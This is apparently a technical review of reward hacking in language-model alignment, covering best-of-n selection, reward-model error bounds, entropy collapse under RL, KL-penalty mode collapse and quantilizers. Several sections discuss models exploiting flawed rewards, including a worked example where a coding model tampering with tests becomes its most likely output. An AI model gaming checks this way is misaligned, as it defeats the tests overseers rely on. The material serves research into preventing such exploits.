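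Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. When scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the divergence for the tilted distribution with the same average reward. The tilted distribution is the optimum of RLHF, so developers can imitate different KL penalties without training a new model for each. The method does not by itself protect against a bad reward model, because it closely approximates the optimum for whatever score it receives.

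Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods in two settings. In the first, they generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They made the proxy reward agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. As the number of samples grew, the true reward rose and then fell for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. From around 50 samples onward, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\beta$ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n, even when the disagreement affected only the top 5% of answers.

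In the second setting, which was closer to practice, an established reward model served as the truth, and much smaller reward models were trained to imitate it using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, 25% of the comparisons had noisy labels. The trained models scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning kept the true reward at its peak. When a trained model disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best choice was to ignore it and sample from the original language model.

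### What a flawed reward model allows

Tuning cannot supply information that the reward model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how close any method that samples and scores answers can come to a better policy $\pi^*$. Their result depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

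where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $r^*$ the true reward. The other is coverage, which measures how readily the original model produces the answers that $\pi^*$ would give:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A lower value of $C$ means better coverage. If one in 20 of the original model's answers is good, and $\pi^*$ gives only the good answers, in the same relative proportions, then $C$ is 20.

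For any selection method, there are cases in which it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

however many answers it samples. (The proof requires $C$ to be at least 16.) With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, the shortfall is 0.11. Only a more accurate reward model or a base model that gives good answers more often can reduce this limit.

Plain best-of-n may not reach the limit even with the ideal $n$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall by

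$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The fraction is the risk that no sample is good enough, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The square root is the damage from reward errors, which grows with $n$ because more samples are more likely to include rare answers where the reward model may be badly wrong. In the example with 1% flawed answers, $\varepsilon^2$ is only about 0.01 on average, but at 100 samples the square root reaches 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

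With the best choice of $n$, best-of-n leaves a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore improves the guarantee for best-of-n only a hundredfold. Best-of-n does worse because $n$ controls both how widely it searches and how much it relies on the reward model.

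Huang and colleagues separate these roles in a method they call inference-time pessimism. Its target distribution is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\gamma}\right\}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution and $c$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below the cutoff have no chance of selection. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas tilting makes it rise exponentially. The formula is the exact optimum for a reward with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of how much each answer's probability ratio departs from 1. Squaring makes large increases in the probability of rare answers very costly.

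To sample from this distribution, the software first draws $n$ answers and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff. It then uses rejection sampling, which means it goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to the target distribution without changing that distribution, so performance cannot fall below a guaranteed level as $n$ grows.

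In the example, with scores equal to quantiles and $\gamma = 0.02$, the cutoff is 0.8 and no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before. The chance of a flawed answer levels off just below 10%, compared with 92% for best-of-256. The average true reward is 0.84, slightly higher than best-of-n achieves at the optimal n.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the small open model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows each method's change in accuracy relative to ordinary sampling, with error margins of about one point.

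| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, plain best-of-n made accuracy worse than no selection, and pessimism prevented the loss without producing a clear gain. With the two strongest reward models, the methods did about equally well. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because the researchers used its best $\gamma$ but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples instead of using its best $n$. On harder mathematics and on science questions, most differences were within the error margins. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because every answer in these tests was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is already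 close to optimal in that case.

### Average reward or win rate

Block, who coauthored that analysis, later defended best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure. Reward models usually learn only from comparisons, so the size of the reward has no clear meaning. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n returns.

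They instead use the win rate, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than an ordinary sample, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner from two ordinary samples. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier negative result relied on rare answers with very high true rewards, and missing those barely lowers the win rate because a huge improvement counts the same as a small one.

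Too large an $n$ still causes reward hacking under this measure, because the guaranteed loss from wrong comparisons grows with $n$. Sriraman and Block propose drawing $n$ answers and choosing at random among the top $1/M$ of them by score, which has the same form as a quantilizer. This makes no answer more than about $M$ times as likely as before, however large $n$ becomes. With $M = 10$, the chance of a flawed answer in the example levels off at 10%, and the average true reward at 0.85. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can do far worse than theirs on win rate. They report no experiments, and developers would still have to choose $M$.

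Win rate has a serious weakness as a measure of safety, because it records which answer is better but not by how much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of an answer that opens with a refusal and then provides the malicious instructions anyway, which is unacceptable but might still beat an answer that provides them directly. A policy whose answers are slightly better 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time has a win rate of about 99%. Win rate suits tasks such as improving a chatbot's style, where a bad answer does little harm. Where a single answer can do great harm, developers need a measure of how bad it is, even if they can only estimate that roughly.

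### Correcting the score

The remedies so far limit how strongly selection relies on the reward model. Two approaches from 2026 try to improve the score itself.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The prediction error is low for familiar answers and higher for unusual ones. They subtract a multiple of this error from each answer's score and return the answer with the highest corrected score. Reinforcement learning researchers had previously added the same kind of error to the reward, as a "curiosity" bonus that encourages an agent to explore.

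They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, drawing up to 512 answers per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two tests also measure how well it transfers. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all values of $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

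| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered almost ten percentage points at 512 samples. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The reward model was so unreliable on BigBench-Hard that almost none of the answers selected by its score were correct.

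A larger predictor network predicted the activations better but gave lower final accuracy, because it also predicted them well for unusual answers and so did not separate those answers from ordinary ones. With the penalty at the same strength, predicting the activations of a random network gave a final accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's own activations.

The improvement may come partly from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though the answer didn't mark the final number as instructed, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Exploits that look like ordinary answers would be harder to detect than a flaw as obvious as a missing marker.

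Caution also shifts selection from the answer the reward model scores highest toward a compromise between that answer and the model's usual behavior. If a model usually complies with a dangerous request, a refusal may lose points for being unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues did not test refusals, although they expect the method to carry over to safety tasks.

The other approach combines several scores. Wang and colleagues extend their tempered-and-tilted formula to any number of language models and reward models, and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. An answer's score is a weighted sum of each language model's log-probability and each reward model's reward, and the weights can be negative. Developers calibrate the weights on a few hundred prompts whose answers they can check. The software draws several answers per prompt, calculates how much true reward the current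 weights would yield, and adjusts the weights to increase it.

HedgeTune is essentially the special case with one language model, whose weight is fixed at 1, and one reward model, whose weight cannot be negative. In the experiment with the faulty reward model, this version therefore had to give the reward model zero weight when that model's accuracy was below about 40%, whereas the full version still gained from a negative weight.

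Wang and colleagues also tested SLOP on GSM8K without a separate reward model. One of four small models wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The researchers set the weights with 200 problems and tested on the other 1,119. The table shows accuracy averaged over 20 to 200 samples. The best-of-n column uses the score that worked best, either a single model's score or a plain sum of scores.

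| Model writing the answers | Ordinary sampling | Strongest best-of-n | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration improved on the strongest best-of-n by one to three points when a weaker model wrote the answers, but added nothing when Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, wrote them. The weights suggest that most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from a stronger model choosing among a weaker model's answers. When Gemma wrote the answers, Phi's weight was 33.9 and Gemma's own was close to zero. This helps a developer who can run the stronger model as a judge but not as a writer, but is less useful to a laboratory that needs to check its best model.

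Combining scores works best when the models make different mistakes. In a simplified version of the problem with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues derive how accuracy depends on the correlation between the models' scores. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, four independent models together are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 90%, and adding more models never raises accuracy above 92%.

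Similarly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that pooling many reward models approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, provided their errors are unbiased. When the reward models share errors, reward hacking persists. For example, if every model in a pool gives its highest scores to the same flawed 1% of answers, best-of-256 will return one of them 92% of the time.

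## How training on a reward narrows a model

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and repeats the selection for every prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that a single sample tends to score well. Entropy usually falls in the process. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes training runs on eleven open models without a KL penalty. Within the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Researchers call such a steep fall entropy collapse. It can stall training because a model that keeps writing the same answer produces nothing better to learn from.

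### Why entropy falls

A widely used way to compare several answers to the same prompt is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Each answer's advantage is the distance of its reward $r_i$ from the group average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

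Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 50% of the time and by a rarer, equally correct method 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn the same advantage whenever they appear. But in groups of eight answers, the common method appears four times on average, and the rare one is missing from 43% of groups. The common method therefore receives about five times as much reinforcement, which makes it more common in the next group. *Part I* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop in which falling entropy reduces exploration, which lowers entropy further.

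Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect of a single update on next-token entropy. In an idealized form of training, and leaving out the clipping described below, it is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, \log \pi)$$

where $\eta$ combines the step size with how often the model reaches that point in an answer. Entropy falls when the better tokens are already the likelier ones, which is common in a competent model. It rises when rare tokens do better, just as the weak tilt broadened the 70/20/10 policy by favoring compliance. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), earlier theoretical work identified tokens that are both likely and advantageous as the main drivers of collapse.

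Clipping adds to the effect. Developers often use one batch of answers for several updates, and clipping keeps the policy from moving too far on that batch. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, further positive updates to it have no effect. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, so it is effectively unrestricted. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28%, which increased entropy and improved the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 36% to 38%. As *UP* (2026) notes, the change is small for rare tokens, since 1% can still rise only to 1.28%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that the higher limit delayed entropy collapse but did not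 prevent it.

Park and colleagues separated the effect of clipping from that of the reward by training models on random rewards. Entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, although there was nothing to learn. Clipping's upper limit, which stops tokens from gaining probability too quickly, lowers entropy, and its lower limit, which stops them from losing probability too quickly, raises it. At the usual symmetric setting, the upper limit has the stronger effect. The fall in entropy depends on the model already being sharp. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training, and at 86% after 360 steps.

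With real rewards, entropy fell even without the upper clipping limit, so clipping is not the only cause of the drop. Removing that limit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced a broader policy, which solved 58.5% of mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 53.5%. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 38.0% and 38.2%.

### A narrow objective

Better sampling and looser clipping cannot preserve variety if the training objective favors a narrow policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone unavoidably collapses a model's distribution, because a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. The KL penalty is the usual protection, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*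 that the best policy under this penalty can be almost as narrow.

That policy is the tilted distribution, and dividing the probabilities of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ removes its normalizing constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 with a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.01 gives odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of the higher-reward answer. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the odds exceed $10^{43}$ to 1.

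Mild human preferences can produce such gaps. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, a standard reward model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. A penalty weight of 1 reproduces the 60/40 split, but a weight of 0.1 gives the preferred answer 98% of the probability. The trained model also inherits the reference model's bias toward some answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this inherited bias can in some cases turn a preference into a split of 100% to 0%, which it calls preference collapse.

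Answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever the penalty weight. In the earlier example, the common method stays five times as likely as the rare one. If it had been 1,000 times as likely at the start, the trained model would in practice produce only the common method. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty does not solve this, although researchers often expect it to preserve variety.

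GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. They give rare answers that score above a threshold just enough extra reward that all answers above it are equally likely under the best policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related method that divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. Both methods rely on the reward to identify good answers. If a rare exploit passes the threshold, the first method makes it as likely as the most common honest answer.

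### Useful sharpening and over-sharpening

Narrowing is desirable when it removes wrong answers. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by the reasoning they use. It defines over-sharpening as sharpening that makes at least one correct type of answer less likely than it was under the reference model, and calls sharpening moderate when this doesn't happen.

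They prove that the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective always sharpens moderately when all correct answers earn the same reward. Over-sharpening comes from estimating the objective with small groups. If type $i$ appears $N_i$ times in a group of $G$ answers, the group pulls the policy toward

$$\hat\pi(i) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\left(\dfrac{N_i A_i}{\beta G}\right)}{Z'}$$

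where $Z'$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A type that is missing from the group has an exponent of zero, so it loses probability whenever $Z'$ is above 1. This is certain to happen if every correct type in the group was more likely than every wrong one. Over-sharpening is therefore a particular risk on prompts the model already handles well.

The table applies this to the problem with two correct methods, using a penalty weight of 1. The group contains five answers by the common method, none by the rare method, and three failures.

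| Policy | Common method | Rare method | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Exact optimum | 76.7% | 15.3% | 8.0% |
| Target from one group of eight | 70.1% | 8.6% | 21.3% |

In the last row, accuracy rises from 60% to 79% while the rare method becomes less likely, so an accuracy score would not reveal the over-sharpening. A single update moves the model only part of the way to this target, but the losses in the rare method's probability can accumulate over many updates.

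Fan and colleagues showed this with a small classifier that earned a reward for labeling a Persian cat either "Cat" or "Persian". In every setting it ended up using only one of the two labels, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on Persians also lowered accuracy on Siamese cats, and the drop was larger when the two inputs were more alike. Narrowing on one prompt can therefore spread to related prompts.

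One proposed remedy gives more weight to successes on prompts where most of the model's sampled attempts failed. With this method, Qwen3-14B solved 78.8% of problems within eight attempts across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative.

The weakness of these definitions for alignment is that "correct" means whatever the checker accepts. If the checker accepts tampering with tests, training that makes both tampering and honest solutions more likely counts as moderate sharpening, and training that removes the tampering counts as over-sharpening.

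### How much narrower are aligned models?

The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible options per token, measures how narrow a finished model's output is. Yang and colleagues found that assistant training reduced it twofold to fivefold in Llama models, across multiple-choice questions, news writing, stories and other tasks. Assistant training explained more of the variation in branching factor than model size, model generation or the detail of the prompt.

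Sampling settings therefore matter less after this training. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding the least likely tokens, accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the Llama-3-70B base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its assistant version. They say assistant models typically lose less than 10% of their accuracy, but the 8B assistant they tested lost about 20%, so small models may be less stable.

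A few opening words may account for much of the narrowing. Yang and colleagues had the 70B base model write answers, with a small assistant model supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor dropped sharply after them. This suggests that the base model can already produce narrow continuations and that assistant training mainly steers it toward them.

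Reinforcement learning is often not the main cause of this narrowing. In one publicly released training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35. PPO, an older algorithm similar to GRPO, then lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, had the same effect as PPO.

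Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7B model. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows each training stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
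|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, which may explain its large early loss of diversity. The small effect of reinforcement learning is consistent with the evidence of entropy collapse, because token entropy can fall without much change in the meaning of final answers, and many of the 15 tasks had little to do with the training rewards. On grade-school mathematics, where the reward applied directly, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

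Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On a set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing wrong programs, but on a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

### Do aligned answers need variety?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, expected moral reasoning to benefit from a method that preserves variety, because a moral dilemma may have several defensible answers while a mathematics problem usually has one right answer. They compared FlowRL, which trains the policy to give each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, with four methods that maximize reward. FlowRL's target is the tempered and tilted distribution with $\alpha = 0$.

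They trained two open models on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed, human-written scoring criteria. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. Scoring every training answer with GPT-5 was too expensive, so they trained a 1.7B model to imitate its judgments. This judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the everyday dilemmas and 69% on the theory questions. The table gives average scores on a scale from −1 to 1.

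| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, everyday | Qwen2.5-7B, theory | Llama-3.1-8B, everyday | Llama-3.1-8B, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

DAPO performed best in every comparison, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment does not necessarily require methods that preserve variety. For each of several questions, they also mapped 500 high-scoring answers by similarity of meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to moral questions formed one tight cluster, while solutions to mathematics problems formed several. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in exchange for a positive review of a poor dress. All six sampled answers, from three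 training methods, recommended writing an honest but constructive review and contacting the brand privately.

The experiment is weaker evidence against variety than it first appears. DAPO, the winner, is not a pure example of narrowing because it includes the raised clipping limit, which its developers introduced to keep entropy up. FlowRL beat the other three reward-maximizing methods in three of the four columns. The scores also average each answer's quality, so eight copies of one good answer score as well as eight different good answers. The tight clusters may partly reflect what the criteria reward, and the models could have exploited the small judge's errors on theory questions. The study supports the narrower claim that a model can score well on these criteria with little variety.

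On questions where people disagree, a narrow policy may leave out legitimate views. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, which contains conversations about contested topics. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

The loss of diversity is clearer in creative writing. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. For the Think version, diversity of word choice rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a measure based on word choice alone would have missed the loss. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned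 models wrote stories less diverse in meaning than those by base models, and that larger tuned models were usually less diverse than smaller ones. Asking a model to brainstorm first did not close the gap.

Even diversity scores that compare meaning can miss a loss of variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found a collapse in the variety of story openings and emotional arcs, even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. The preliminary diagnosis is reward exploitation, in which training amplified preferences that were only implicit in the data. A developer who checks only the usual diversity scores could therefore overlook an exploit that affects the structure of answers.

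### When an exploit becomes the likeliest answer

A low temperature suppresses an exploit only while the exploit is less likely than the alternatives. Suppose a coding model tampers with the tests in 1% of its answers, and the first token determines whether it tampers. Its honest programs pass 80% of the tests and earn a reward of 0.8, while tampering earns 1. The odds formula gives the share of answers in which the model tampers after training, and the table shows how sampling settings then change that share.

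| KL penalty weight | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.01% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 23% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 69% | 100% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 99.998% | 100% | 94% |

The effect of temperature reverses at a weight of about 0.043, where tampering and honest work are equally likely. Greedy decoding produces the exploit every time below that weight and never above it, so an evaluator who tests only at temperature zero would miss the exploit at higher weights. An exploit that is always written the same way, like the single line of tampering code in the earlier example, can become the most likely output even before tampering as a whole is as likely as honest work.

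A checker that only passes or fails each program gives tampering no advantage over a correct program, so training doesn't change their relative odds. But on hard tasks, the model can still end up tampering in most of its answers. If a model solves a task honestly 0.5% of the time, tampers 1% of the time and otherwise fails, removing the failures leaves a model that tampers in two thirds of its answers. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would then raise tampering to 80%.

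## Penalties and bonuses meant to prevent reward exploitation

Training on a flawed reward can turn a rare exploit into a model's most likely answer. A natural response is to optimize less hard, so that the policy doesn't concentrate on whatever scores highest. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. A proxy reward is mostly right about the answers a model usually gives, and makes its worst mistakes on rare ones.
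2. A rare answer does little damage as long as it stays rare.
3. If no answer becomes much more likely than it was, the damage therefore stays limited.
4. A policy that spreads its probability over many answers hasn't made any of them much more likely.

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability over many outputs, but it does not keep the policy close to the original model. A policy that writes a different random string every time has very high entropy, yet each of those strings is far more likely than it was under the original model. To prevent reward exploitation, there is a better case for limiting how far a policy moves from a trusted one, which quantilizers and KL penalties do in different ways.

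### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the first three steps into a method with a guarantee. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction. For a language model, the trusted distribution could be the original model's answers, and a reward model could rank them.

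If the fraction is $q$, every answer in it becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other answer becomes impossible. Let $c(y)$ be the harm an answer does, which is zero or positive. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c(y)] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \le \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c(y)]$$

where $\pi_q$ is the quantilizer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the trusted distribution. With $q$ = 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that the developers never thought to measure.

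Sriraman and Block's method of choosing at random among the top-scoring answers is a quantilizer. With $q$ = 10%, it has a 10% chance of returning an answer from the flawed 1%, which is exactly the limit of $1/q$ times 1%. Best-of-n has a similar limit, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, because it can return only an answer that is among its $n$ samples, and an answer's chance of being sampled is at most $n$ times its original probability. Best-of-10 returns a flawed answer 9.6% of the time, just under its limit of 10%.

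Under the same limit, the quantilizer has an expected proxy quantile of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10, and a higher average true reward. This fits a result that MIRI reports from Taylor's paper, that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

### What the guarantee requires

The trusted distribution must itself be safe. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every 1,000 answers to some prompt, and the reward model scores those answers highly, a quantilizer with $q$ = 10% will give them in one of every 100. If the model already tampers with tests in 10% of its answers, the same quantilizer could tamper every time. Even when a risk is tiny, multiplying it by ten matters if a single bad answer could do enormous harm.

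The factors multiply when an agent makes several choices in a row. An agent that quantilizes five successive decisions separately with $q$ = 10% can make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A language model would therefore have to rank complete answers or plans instead of single tokens or steps.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He treats the true reward as the sum of the proxy and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the reward of people's demonstrations by at most $k$ on average. If the hidden part can only lower the reward, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus $k/q$, and some quantilizer always gives the best available guarantee.

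Other assumptions favor other methods. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the demonstrations. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might keep the rare hidden disasters in the demonstrations and drop the rare hidden benefits that could make up for them.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better only on the hopping task, with $q$ = 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions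 for the guarantee. The experiments show that staying close to human behavior avoids these exploits, but they give only weak evidence that quantilizing improves on plain imitation.

### Two objectives with different targets

An entropy bonus looks similar to a KL penalty in the training objective but leads to a very different policy. In the table, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the power $\alpha$ used for sharpening.

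| Method | Training maximizes | Optimal policy is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ |
| Entropy bonus | $\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi)$ | $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$ |

The reference model appears only in the first row. Expanding the KL divergence shows how the two are related:

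$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

A KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a reward for answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. An entropy bonus alone is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference model that gives every string the same probability and would therefore produce gibberish.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer with a reward of 1 and a million nonsense strings with a reward of 0. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha = 0.1$, the optimal policy weights the good answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and each nonsense string by 1, so the good answer gets about 2% of the probability. With a KL penalty of the same weight instead, each output's weight is also multiplied by its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives the good answer only 1% of the time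 and nonsense otherwise, the good answer's weight is about 220 and the nonsense strings' combined weight is 0.99, so the optimal policy gives the good answer 99.6% of the time.

A language model can produce far more than a million strings. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $e^{1192}$ strings of 100 tokens, so a single good answer among them would need a bonus weight below about 0.0008 to reach a probability of one half. Lowering the weight from 0.00085 to 0.00083 changes the optimal policy from writing almost only nonsense to writing almost only the good answer. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, but the example suggests why a suitable weight is hard to find.

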